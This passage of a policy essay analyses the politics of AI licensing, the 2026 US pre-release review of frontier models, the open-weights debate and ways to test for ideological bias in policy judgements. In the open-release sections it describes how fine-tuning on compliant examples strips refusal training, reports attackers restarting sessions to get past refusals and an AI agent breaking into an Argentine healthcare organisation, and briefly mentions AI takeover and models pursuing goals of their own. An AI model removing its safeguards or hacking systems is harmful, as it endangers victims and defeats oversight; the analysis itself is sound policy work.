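Toner explains the quarrel with a contrast from Virginia Postrel's *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), which Thierer had recommended to her. Postrel contrasts "dynamism", a world of constant creation, discovery and competition, with "stasis", a regulated world that values stability and control, where people must justify new ideas to boards and commissions. She thought this contrast explained some disputes of the 1990s better than left and right did. For example, right-wing defenders of sovereignty and left-wing defenders of social justice both opposed free trade.

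Toner doesn't think that AI safety is inherently stasist, but she sees stasism in several of its habits besides its support for licensing. Many of her colleagues long assumed that having fewer leading AI projects, perhaps ideally only one, would be safer because they would be easier to coordinate and supervise. Some ask each other for a "theory of victory", and most of the answers she has heard involve a single project building AGI and leave the question of what happens next for later. She also says that people in AI safety often fixate on Bostrom's black balls without seeming to care how their proposed solutions would harm a world that has none.

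Toner is an insider, so this is a significant concession to the libertarians. She admits that some safety proposals paid too little attention to how well decentralised trial and error finds solutions that no planner had thought of and exposes mistakes while they are still small. But she also thinks AI itself threatens dynamism. People could use it to seize and keep power, AI systems could take over, or humans could gradually lose the ability to steer their own future. She wants to prevent those outcomes without concentrating power. She favours transparency, protection for whistleblowers, independent auditors and protective technologies, though she says she doesn't really have solutions.

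Her contrast is more useful for explaining why people dislike a proposal than for deciding whether to adopt it. Licensing ten companies and watching every person on Earth are both stasist, but watching everyone would restrict freedom and discovery far more.

### Approval before release in 2026

Approval before release came back in 2026 under President Trump, who had promised to free AI from government constraints. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) attributes the change to a new class of models that can find security flaws extremely quickly. The first was Anthropic's Mythos, which the company withheld from the public.

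Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of hacking ability. The order states that nothing in its section on releases authorises a mandatory licence. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the White House reportedly edited the order in response to industry concerns.

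Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, which removed them from public access. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared it for broad release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August article from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, describes these events. The administration had also begun to choose which companies got early access to new models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), though a White House official denied that it approves releases.

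Officials finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* which models the framework covers. Conner also wrote the August article, so both pieces give one critic's view.

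In 2023 progressives mostly worried that companies would control the licensing office, but the August article warns of control by the president. It describes how the administration could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a model while refusing the Democratic one, or hold back one company's model while clearing that of a rival in which the president's family has invested. These abuses are hypothetical, but with unpublished rules, outsiders could not detect them. The Center for American Progress still wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

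In September, a Senate draft would have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By early December, Congress had three more detailed proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

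| Measure | Who tests the model | Control over release |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2026 | The government, if the developer agrees | None under the order itself, though officials have used export controls |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No release without approval |
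| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block them |

Only the MONITOR Act, from Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would create a full licensing system. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican backer, and most of its measures would not start for 18 months. The original FRONTIER Act had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors in July, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) shows that it would have licensed independent testers instead of developers. Congress has passed none of these bills. State laws go less far. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes those in California, New York and Illinois as built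 around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

The June order also suggests that a commitment to the security state doesn't rule out review before release. The order opens by crediting America's lead in AI to the refusal to regulate heavily, yet it lets a security agency set the threshold for review. Support for review, like support for chip tracking, depends partly on who does the checking and why.

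### Libertarians who support some regulation

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, calls himself a libertarian in most ways that matter for policy. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he opposes nearly all AI regulation, including pauses, bans and rules on algorithmic discrimination. His one exception is for catastrophes that people could cause by misusing advanced AI, such as cyberattacks on hospitals and power plants.

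Ball's reasons are mostly libertarian. Such catastrophes are very bad, and defending people against attack is a central reason for having a state. Markets also give companies little incentive to prevent losses larger than they could pay. If a model enabled an attack that did $5 trillion of damage, a company worth $800 billion would go bankrupt long before it had covered the loss. Ball also expects security agencies to try to monopolise AI once they understand what it can do, so he thinks people who distrust the state should define its role narrowly while they can. He wants private institutions to stand between the government and the developers.

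Ball also says that most libertarians who share his fear of a state monopoly have responded by denying that the catastrophic risks exist. If he is right, this is solution aversion in AI policy. But he gives no examples, and some of those libertarians may simply find the evidence weak.

He is sceptical that AI will try to kill or enslave humanity, so he is only a partial example of a libertarian in the safety community. Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist blogger, is a better example. He takes the risk of extinction seriously and campaigns against regulations such as the Jones Act, which restricts shipping between American ports. In 2024 he supported California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to have safety plans but not to get government approval. After the governor vetoed it, he warned that politicians would turn to rules on every use of AI, which he expected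 to do far more harm without preventing a catastrophe. Both men's distrust of the state affected which regulation they wanted, but it didn't stop them from considering regulation.

### How far party predicted support

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, around the time of Altman's testimony. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 75% to 84% among Democrats, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans.

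The gap between the parties halved, from 32 points to 16. If each wave included about 200 respondents from each party, chance alone could explain much of that narrowing, but not the whole 25-point rise among Republicans. ChatGPT came out between the two waves, though Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other causes. Even so, the party difference is not a fixed barrier, because it shrank this much in a year.

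They also found that Republican officials supported regulation less than Democrats did, but that the two parties gave similar answers to most questions about AI's risks and benefits. Solution aversion predicts that people who dislike regulation will also play down the danger. That had not happened much among these officials by 2023, perhaps because they did not yet associate the danger with a particular remedy. The main question was only about regulation in general, so an official could support regulation and still oppose licences.

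### Does agreement between opponents count against licensing?

When a libertarian and a progressive both reject a remedy, the strength of that evidence against it depends on how often each would also reject a good one. People may still conclude that the remedy must be bad, since the two agree on so little. Suppose libertarians reject 95% of bad licensing schemes and 85% of good ones. Their rejection multiplies the odds that a scheme is bad by only about 1.1. If progressives, who are more willing to regulate, reject 60% of bad schemes and 30% of good ones, their rejection doubles the odds. If the two groups judge independently, a scheme that began with an even chance of being bad has a 69% chance after both reject it.

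These figures are invented, but they show why an objection to a remedy is stronger evidence when it comes from someone whose politics would normally favour it. By the same reasoning, Ball's support for rules on catastrophic risk is stronger evidence for them than a progressive's support would be.

Libertarians and progressives both argued that licensing would benefit large companies, so their criticisms were not independent, and repeating an argument doesn't make it stronger. Their other objections differ. Thierer fears that a licence would stop too much, while Narayanan and Kapoor thought it would stop too little. Both objections could be right if a licence restrained careful developers and missed reckless ones. But someone who accepted only Thierer's would want a narrower licence, while someone who accepted only Narayanan and Kapoor's might want stricter enforcement. The two camps' agreement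 is therefore modest evidence against the licences proposed in 2023, and weaker evidence against a law with published standards, a deadline and a right of appeal.

The conclusion of Toner's workshops is better evidence, because it came from a community that had favoured licensing and tried to work out the details. But it applied to 2023, when a licensing office would have had few tests to rely on. Since June 2026 the US government has shown that it can hold back a model. Nobody outside the government can yet judge whether it holds back the right models, because the tests are classified and the framework is unpublished.

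## Why is open release a safeguard to some and a hazard to others?

A government can block a model only while its developer controls the weights. Opponents of open release fear it mainly because nobody can recall published weights. Supporters value it for much the same reason, since no government or company can take the model away from its users.

Developers of closed models keep the weights private and let customers use the model over the internet, so they can filter requests, ban a customer or withdraw the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that set open models apart, each with a benefit and a hazard.

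| Property | Benefit | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can get the weights | Universities and small companies can work with advanced models | So can criminals and hostile armies |
| Users can modify the model | A local group can adapt it to a neglected language | Users can remove its safeguards |
| It runs on the user's own machines | A hospital can keep patients' records in the building | Banning a user has no effect |
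| Nobody can withdraw it | Scientists can repeat an experiment on the same model years later | A dangerous model stays in circulation |
| The developer can't monitor its use | Dissidents can use it without a company watching | Nobody notices a user planning an attack |

Users remove safeguards mainly by fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further. A developer teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests by training it on examples of refusals. Someone who has the weights can then train it on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. This takes far less computing power than the original training, which already stored the dangerous knowledge in the weights. Closed models have a milder form of this problem, since some developers let customers fine-tune them too.

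### The case for openness

Free-software advocates argue from experience. Since the 1980s programmers have published code that anyone may read and correct, and much of the internet now runs on it. In 2023 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, applied the lesson to AI. Its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* says that public access and scrutiny make technology "safer, not more dangerous". More than 1,800 people signed it, including Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute and Anjney Midha of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The two disagree sharply about regulating companies, but both wanted models that no single company controls.

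Academics need access to open models for some of their work. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, said that losing the Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Kapoor and colleagues explain that closed developers regularly retire old models, after which nobody can repeat experiments on them, and that several kinds of interpretability, security and safety research require model weights. So a safety researcher who opposes open release opposes something that part of her own field relies on.

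Opponents of concentrated power object that a closed model's developer alone decides what the model may do for millions of people. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, December 2026) goes further and presents open models as the only thing that lets activists fight authoritarianism. That is an exaggeration, since activists fought authoritarian governments long before AI, and those governments can download the same models.

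Open release also spreads control over how models are used more than control over who can make them. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023, would cost about $6 million in rented computing. They doubted that open models would do much to reduce concentration among chip makers and cloud companies.

### The case against

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues accepted that publishing software, and AI so far, had done more good than harm. But they expected some future models to be able to help people build biological weapons or attack power grids and hospitals, and argued that developers should not publish such models, "at least not initially".

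Seger and colleagues also explained why experience with software might mislead. When a programmer finds a flaw in ordinary code, someone can usually fix it, and most users want to install the fix. Flaws in a large model take more time and money to find, and it is often unclear how to fix them. An attacker who benefits from a flaw will keep the old version. Publishing the weights also helps attackers discover tricks that work against the model. For these reasons, the researchers expected openness to help attackers more than defenders as models improved.

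Seger and colleagues looked for safer ways to get three benefits that supporters claim for open release: outside evaluation, faster progress and wider control over AI. Developers could release a model in stages, give researchers and auditors special access, and let the public take part in decisions about it. They reject open release for some models, but only after considering these benefits. The weak point of their proposal is that researchers with special access still depend on the company's permission. Seger and colleagues admit that the alternatives have shortcomings.

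Their argument doesn't require anyone to be sure that a model is dangerous, because a developer who waits can still release the model later, whereas an open release can't be undone. Suppose, for illustration, that open release is worth $10 million a month to society, and that three months of testing would reliably reveal whether the model could cause a $5 billion disaster. Waiting costs $30 million, which is worthwhile if the chance of a disaster is 1%, because it avoids an expected loss of $50 million. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss is only $5 million, and the developer should release the model immediately. Irreversibility therefore justifies a delay only if the danger is likely enough and the tests are good enough to find it.

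Many safety researchers also worry that a model might pursue goals of its own. A company could shut down a closed model that did this, but nobody could find and delete every copy of an open one.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues objected that most people who warned about open models did not say what the models added to existing dangers. They called this the marginal risk, and measured it against closed models or older technology such as web search. In their view, a complete assessment covers the attackers, the risk and defences that would exist without open models, evidence of what open models add, how easily defenders could respond, and the assumptions made.

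They checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' treatment of cyberattacks, though they stressed that an incomplete study might still be right. They then applied the method to two dangers and got one result in favor of open models and one against. For hackers' automated searches for software weaknesses, they judged the marginal risk low, because hackers already had tools for this and nobody was known to have succeeded with an open model. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, they judged it considerable, because users could adapt open image models to depict a particular victim and many of the models ran on a phone.

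How much harm open release appears to do depends on what it is compared with. Suppose hackers would carry out 100 successful attacks a year with older tools, 160 if they could also misuse closed models, and 200 if they had open models too. Open models then add 40 attacks to the 160 that would happen with closed models, but people who compare 200 with 100 will also blame open models for the 60 that closed models add.

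Comparing each new model with those already published can also hide a gradual increase in attacks. If each of ten successive releases raises the number of attacks by 5%, each increase looks minor, but the total increase is 63%.

### Who dismissed the other side?

Mozilla's signatories called the idea that only tight proprietary control can protect against large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". Few of their serious opponents held that view. Seger and colleagues, for example, wanted to withhold some models, perhaps temporarily, under government oversight. The signatories conceded that criminals could abuse open models, but said the same of proprietary technology. They did not discuss the fact that a company can withdraw a closed model but not an open one, which is the difference that matters most to opponents.

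The public statement was too short for much analysis, but some of its signatories did that analysis soon afterwards. The 2024 paper on marginal risk had 25 authors, at least nine of whom had signed the statement. One of the nine, Stella Biderman of the open research group EleutherAI, had also given feedback to Seger and colleagues. These signatories were evidently willing to examine the other side's case.

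Kapoor and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not consider "speculative AI takeover scenarios". The omission is defensible because they were studying deliberate misuse, but someone who cites the paper as a general finding that open models add little risk has skipped the danger that worries MIRI most. They also acknowledge that their method can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. Mozilla (2024) was less cautious the following month, when it listed "unknown unknown" security risks among the claims it planned to contest.

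### What attackers did in 2026

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining software meant for testing networks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to closed models. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) also quotes Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, who said it was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Some of the groups use older open models such as DeepSeek's. Loui called these models' safeguards "easy to overcome" and said that an attacker who gets a refusal can simply start again.

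An attacker gave an AI agent the name of a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked for a way in, without explaining how to look for one. The agent found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes. The 2024 judgement that nobody was known to have succeeded with an open model therefore seems out of date, though CyberScoop does not name the model used in this attack.

But the same report also partly supports the case for openness. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that the attackers' tools "provide no new capability" to a typical attacker. The attackers exploited known weaknesses, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper. Cheaper and more frequent attacks are still a marginal risk, though a less alarming one than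 new kinds of attack. The published accounts also don't separate attacks that used open models from those that used resold access to closed ones. Without open models, some attackers would presumably have paid a reseller, whose accounts a company can at least shut down.

Supporters of open release had given their main answer in July 2026, in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter from 25 companies and organisations. The signatories admitted that nobody can control weights after release, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. CrowdStrike signed the letter, so its analyst's account of attackers using DeepSeek doesn't contradict its position.

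The British evidence doesn't fit this answer well. David Chismon, an official at the cyber agency, argued in September that AI currently helps attackers more than defenders, because defenders can't use it as freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). If he is right, more models won't help defenders much until they can safely use them on the systems they protect. The organisations hit by these attacks mostly needed to install existing patches.

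### Security strategists and open models

People with a security-state commitment have reasons both to favour and to fear open release. The NTIA, the agency that advised President Biden against restrictions in 2024, warned that rivals could use American open models to improve their armed forces and intelligence services, "perhaps substantially". It also thought sharing models could strengthen ties with allies and developing countries.

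Some strategists already leaned towards openness. In June 2024, an article from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) called open AI a national-security imperative and warned that Chinese start-ups were beginning to win the race. In November, another CNAS article (2024) made a similar case but acknowledged that developers can't watch for dangerous uses of open models.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model whose abilities surprised many Americans. That July the Trump administration endorsed open models in its AI Action Plan, arguing that they had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards (text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reports that some officials still worried that China was benefiting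 from American openness.

The plan's argument was about influence, and R1 made it more urgent. R1 also showed that China could make capable open models itself, so withholding American weights would deny China less than people had assumed. This lowered the marginal military risk of American openness, but it was not evidence that criminals would find open models less useful.

In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open model nearly as capable as the best American ones. Earlier in the year, the best open models had trailed closed ones by about 15%, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model through distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and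 Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), and reports suggested that officials might ban Chinese models.

By mid-November the government had restricted none of the Chinese models. It was considering a rule that would make American companies disclose which ones they use, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). China hawks fear that American companies will come to depend on Chinese models. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and in October the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese.

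In 2025 officials wanted the world to build on American open models because that would give the United States influence, and in 2026 they feared Chinese models because those would give China influence. Their belief about what open models do stayed the same while the leading supplier changed, so strategy explains the reversal better than new evidence about safety does. A disclosure rule for companies like Airbnb also fits this explanation, because it would not hinder a hacker.

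The Chinese government also has doubts about open release. Xi Jinping called for encouraging openness in a July 2026 speech, but *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that Xi also called for security and "controllability" in that speech. In October, Beijing announced draft export controls that might limit open releases.

### Who changed position?

On 22 July 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open models. Two days later, Nvidia published the industry letter on open weights. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

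Nobody had published new evidence about misuse in those few days. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) thinks the two companies reconsidered because their absence had become news. The change was also smaller than it seemed, since OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told journalists on 23 July that the company believed in "access" (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement the company published on 27 July. He opposed a ban on American companies using open models, because the people who misuse them "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". But he disputed the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders. He feared that in biology an attacker might quickly make a dangerous virus from common materials, while a defence would take years. He wanted governments to require safety tests for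 all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and to use the results to judge how risky open models are.

Amodei engaged with his opponents' argument, though his company sells closed models and would gain from stricter treatment of open ones. Masnick gave the danger less attention. He argued that distillation is a form of learning, not theft, and that restrictions would leave the world building on Chinese tools. But he dismissed the government's action against Anthropic's Fable model as "freaking out" over nothing, without discussing what the model could do.

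Even using the same test for open and closed models would not be neutral. Seger and colleagues say that testers must consider how people could alter a model after release. An open model would then have to remain safe after hostile fine-tuning, which a closed model might never face. A test without fine-tuning would be easier to pass but would not measure the main hazard. Researchers at AE Studio and Anthropic are working on training methods that might make open models safer, and success would weaken the case against publishing them.

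Meta championed open release for years, but a test may have changed its position. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* quotes an assessment that one of Meta's models "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing", and links this to a "high risk" threshold that applies before the company adds safeguards. Meta may also have had a commercial reason, since a strong model is easier to sell if it stays closed. The company still signed the July letter and still publishes the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer.

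## How can a researcher tell an ideological filter from a sound judgement?

Because an ideological filter and a considered rejection can end in the same verdict, a researcher has to look at how people reached it and what would make them give it up. Five tests help:

- Equal standards: did they hold this remedy to a higher standard of feasibility than its rivals?
- Stable verdict: did their reasons change while their conclusion stayed the same?
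- Relabelling: does the verdict change when only the sponsor or purpose changes?
- Prediction: do people's politics predict their verdicts, after allowing for their estimates of risk and feasibility?
- Reversal: can they name evidence that would change their minds?

A researcher needs a group of people to run the relabelling and prediction tests, but can apply the other three to one person's published work. All five tests examine a verdict on a remedy, so they don't help when nobody listed the remedy.

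### Equal standards

A researcher can list the questions an author asked about a rejected remedy, then check whether the author asked the same questions about the remedies they preferred. Sotala and Yampolskiy's 2013 survey is the clearest case of uneven questioning, because they treated the lack of a precedent as an argument against bans but not against merging with machines. Aschenbrenner was also stricter with a treaty than with his own plan, and Grace complained of a double standard among her colleagues.

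People are often more sceptical of unwelcome claims. In a 2009 experiment that Javdani and Chang describe, Robert MacCoun and Susannah Paletz showed members of the public made-up research findings on controversial topics. Participants were more doubtful of findings that challenged their beliefs.

But unequal demands can be fair, because some remedies do more harm than others if they fail. Suppose success is worth 100 points. One remedy has a 10% chance of success and does no harm if it fails, so it is worth 10 points on average. Another has a 40% chance of success but does 80 points of damage if it fails, so it loses 8 points on average. A reviewer who demands much better odds from the riskier remedy is applying the same standard to both. For the same reason, people can fairly demand more evidence before an open release than before one the developer can withdraw.

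A researcher will find it harder to judge how much weight a lack of precedent deserves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics tended to distrust such arguments as a way of forecasting. One commenter asked whether the worried group trusted these arguments on other subjects too, because trusting them only about AI might be special pleading. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can simply point to the historical record.

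A researcher could test for an ideological filter by comparing people's reactions to two similar arguments with different politics. Caplan's case that a world government might last forever has several steps and no precedent, like the theoretical case for extinction risk. Someone who accepts the extinction argument but dismisses Caplan's as speculation may be using two standards, and so may a libertarian who does the opposite. To show that their judgement is sound, they would have to point to a weak step in the argument they reject.

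### Stable verdict

If someone loses an argument and immediately produces another for the same conclusion, the first argument may never have been their reason. Economists' views on the minimum wage show how this can happen without anyone being dishonest. For *Why Do Economists Disagree About Policy?* (1997), Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba surveyed specialists at 40 leading American universities in 1996. They asked labour economists how many teenage jobs a higher minimum wage would destroy and, separately, whether they favoured raising it.

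Economists were then arguing bitterly about how many jobs the minimum wage eliminates, but their estimates barely predicted who favoured raising it. A relationship appeared when Fuchs and colleagues removed one extreme answer, then disappeared when they controlled for the economists' values. The researchers suggest that labour economists may have cared more about how the minimum wage redistributes income than about job losses. If so, settling the dispute about job losses would have changed few of their minds about raising it. However, only 65 labour economists replied, so the survey could have missed a moderate relationship.

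This test can mislead because a good conclusion often has several good reasons, and people tend to offer the one they think will persuade their audience. Their confidence should still fall when they lose one. Suppose a reviewer starts at even odds that licensing is a bad idea, then finds two independent objections that each triple those odds. The odds are now nine to one, or 90%. If somebody refutes one objection, the odds drop to three to one, or 75%, so she can reasonably still oppose licensing, but with less confidence.

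If a critic says that a halt to AI training would fail because nobody could verify it, an interviewer can ask whether they would support a halt with perfect verification. The answer may reveal another objection, which could be a better one.

The debate about slowing AI down shows little sign of people changing their reasons while keeping the same conclusion. Doubts about feasibility dominated it for two decades, and many researchers changed their conclusion once those doubts eased. The chip industry comes closer to this pattern. Nvidia's chief executive first said there was no evidence of chip smuggling, and a trade association later doubted that tracking chips was feasible. But these were different speakers, and the industry's interest in selling chips explains both statements at least as well as ideology does.

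### Relabelling: an experiment on economists

Relabelling detects verdicts that depend on who proposed something or what they wanted it for. The best model for such a test is an experiment that Javdani and Chang ran between October 2017 and April 2018 with 2,425 economists in 19 countries. Each economist rated the same 15 statements on a five-step scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Most participants saw each statement attributed at random to either a mainstream author or someone further from the mainstream. The same statement could be attributed to Friedrich Hayek in one economist's survey and Sigmund Freud in another's. The remaining participants saw no names.

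When a statement was attributed to a mainstream name, the economists' average agreement was about 3.6 out of 5. Attributing it to a less mainstream name lowered average agreement by 0.26 points, or 7.3%, equivalent to about one economist in four moving down a point. The drop was 22% of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers vary. Agreement fell on 12 of the 15 statements, yet 82% of the economists said that people should judge a claim only by its content.

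Removing the name lowered agreement even more, by 0.41. Statements with a less mainstream name therefore got more agreement than statements with no name, which suggests that some of the effect was respect for authority rather than ideology. The economists' own politics help to separate the two. Replacing a mainstream name with a less mainstream one, usually someone further left, lowered agreement by 5% of a standard deviation among economists on the far left and by 36% among those on the far right. The effect of removing names did not differ reliably with politics.

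Javdani and Chang conclude that the economists were biased. They argue that if mainstream authors were more reliable, economists of every political view would mark down non-mainstream authors equally. That doesn't quite follow, because an economist on the right may have read left-wing authors carefully and found them unreliable, while an equally careful colleague on the left reached the opposite opinion. The experiment shows that authors' names changed the ratings and that the change depended on the economists' politics, but it can't show whether anyone's trust was unreasonable. Javdani and Chang also estimate very roughly that only 15% of the people they invited took part. They have since run a similar experiment on 2,735 economics students in ten countries, described in LISER's *Are economics students more influenced by source authority than argument substance*.

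### A worked example

In an invented example of the same test on AI safety, an experimenter gives 100 reviewers the same plan for monitoring chips and splits them at random into two groups of 50. The experimenter labels the plan "export control" in one group's copies and "treaty verification" in the other's. The reviewers judge whether the plan would work well enough to accept. In the "export control" group, 31 reviewers (62%) accept it, compared with 19 (38%) in the "treaty verification" group.

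The gap is 24 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much such a gap varies by chance, is the square root of (0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 50) + (0.38 × 0.62 ÷ 50), or about 9.7 points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of about 5 to 43 points. The real effect could be small or very large, but it is probably not zero.

Because the reviewers received their labels at random, the label probably caused the gap. But the gap doesn't show which label led to better judgements, since the reviewers may have been too hard on the treaty or too easy on export control. It also doesn't show that politics was responsible. Testing that would require comparing reviewers with different politics, and 100 people are too few. If half of them held a security-state commitment, the gap within that half would have a margin of error of about 27 points.

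This reasoning also assumes that both groups judged the same plan, although reviewers may have learned something real about enforcement from the label. The US government can punish an American company that hides a sale from export controls, whereas treaty inspectors may need permission to enter a building from the government that is cheating. Suppose every reviewer, whatever their politics, accepts a plan if they expect it to catch most cheats. If 62% expect that of export control and 38% expect it of treaty verification, the result is the same 24-point gap without any bias, and we could not infer anything about an ideological filter from the experiment.

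Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) explain in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* that a label meant to change one belief often changes others. For example, people who read that a country is a democracy also change their guesses about where it is. If they are then less willing to attack it, its political system may not be the reason. Dafoe and colleagues recommend placebo questions, which ask about background facts that the label shouldn't affect. In the chip example, the experimenter could ask how likely inspectors are to get into a suspicious building. If the two groups give different answers, they were not judging the same plan.

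Dafoe and colleagues also tested ways to prevent the problem. Asking people to think about a scenario in the abstract didn't work. Spelling out background details worked, but only for those details and closely related ones, so the monitoring plan should specify who inspects, how much notice they give, who sees the results and what the penalties are. A more ambitious method is to describe a situation in which chance determined the feature of interest. The researcher could write that engineers designed the plan for both purposes and that a lottery decided which programme would try it first. This method tended to reduce differences in all the background beliefs, but it has other problems, such as making the story sound contrived.

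Each reviewer should also see only one label. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) reports an informal audit in which an AI model rated a policy argument, then rated the same text under the names of politicians, think tanks and campaign groups, usually in a single conversation. In eight runs the ratings never changed, while in another they varied by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper treats these results only as a hypothesis to test, because a rating may depend on names that appeared earlier in the conversation. Human reviewers who saw several labels could also guess the purpose of the experiment and make their answers consistent.

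Chip tracking is the real case closest to this example. Republicans ended a reporting rule at home and later backed tracking abroad, but the details of the policy changed along with its purpose. Similarly, between 2023 and 2026 some progressives became more open to a pause, but both its sponsors and the evidence of danger changed over that period.

### Prediction

If two people agree about how dangerous AI is and how well a remedy would work, but one rejects the remedy, their politics may explain the difference. With a large enough survey, a researcher can estimate how much politics adds:

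verdict = a + b × risk + c × feasibility + d × politics

The researcher estimates *a* to *d* by fitting the equation to people's answers. The researcher is interested in *d*, the average difference in verdict between people who are one step apart politically but give the same estimates of risk and feasibility.

Fuchs and colleagues fitted equations like this to economists' policy views. They recorded the economists' values (opinions on redistribution, equality and individual responsibility), their party, and their economic estimates relevant to each policy. Values predicted policy views much better than the estimates did. Party predicted many policy views by itself but added little once values were in the equation, so a survey of AI researchers should measure values as well as party.

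No published survey of AI safety researchers has done this for the remedies in dispute. AE Studio's 2024 survey comes closest, but its model of support for a pause did not control for how likely each researcher thought a catastrophe was. Berg, who co-authored the survey, still concluded in a forum comment that liberty "generally mediates researchers' willingness to support pausing". A mediator is a link in a causal chain, and the model can't show that liberty is one.

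*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) recorded AI researchers' left-right position, their views on governing AI systems that might have experiences, and the risks they saw in such systems. It used politics to predict governance views and perceived risks separately. Someone with the data could get closer to a proper test, though on a different subject, by checking whether politics still predicts governance views after controlling for perceived risk.

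Surveys of other groups give mixed results. When Lundgren and Tallberg asked people in seven countries whether AI requires regulation, those who saw high risks or knew more about AI agreed more strongly, while left-right ideology and trust in government made no difference. But party predicted support for regulation among the American local officials whom Hatz and colleagues surveyed. An international average can hide a political division within one country or within part of a population. In *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), for example, politics mattered more among people who saw AI mainly as a risk than among those who saw it as an opportunity.

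The test can miss a filter if politics affects the estimates themselves. Suppose a libertarian's dislike of treaties leads her to rate every treaty as infeasible. Adjusting for her feasibility estimates then removes the effect the researcher is looking for. Borjas and Breznau said the first analysis of the immigration teams had this problem. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, support for legal requirements depended largely on whether people thought existing European rules were adequate. Their politics may have influenced what they considered adequate, so this result isn't clear evidence of independent judgement. Researchers can partly avoid the problem by asking feasibility questions with checkable answers, such as how often inspectors caught violations of past arms treaties.

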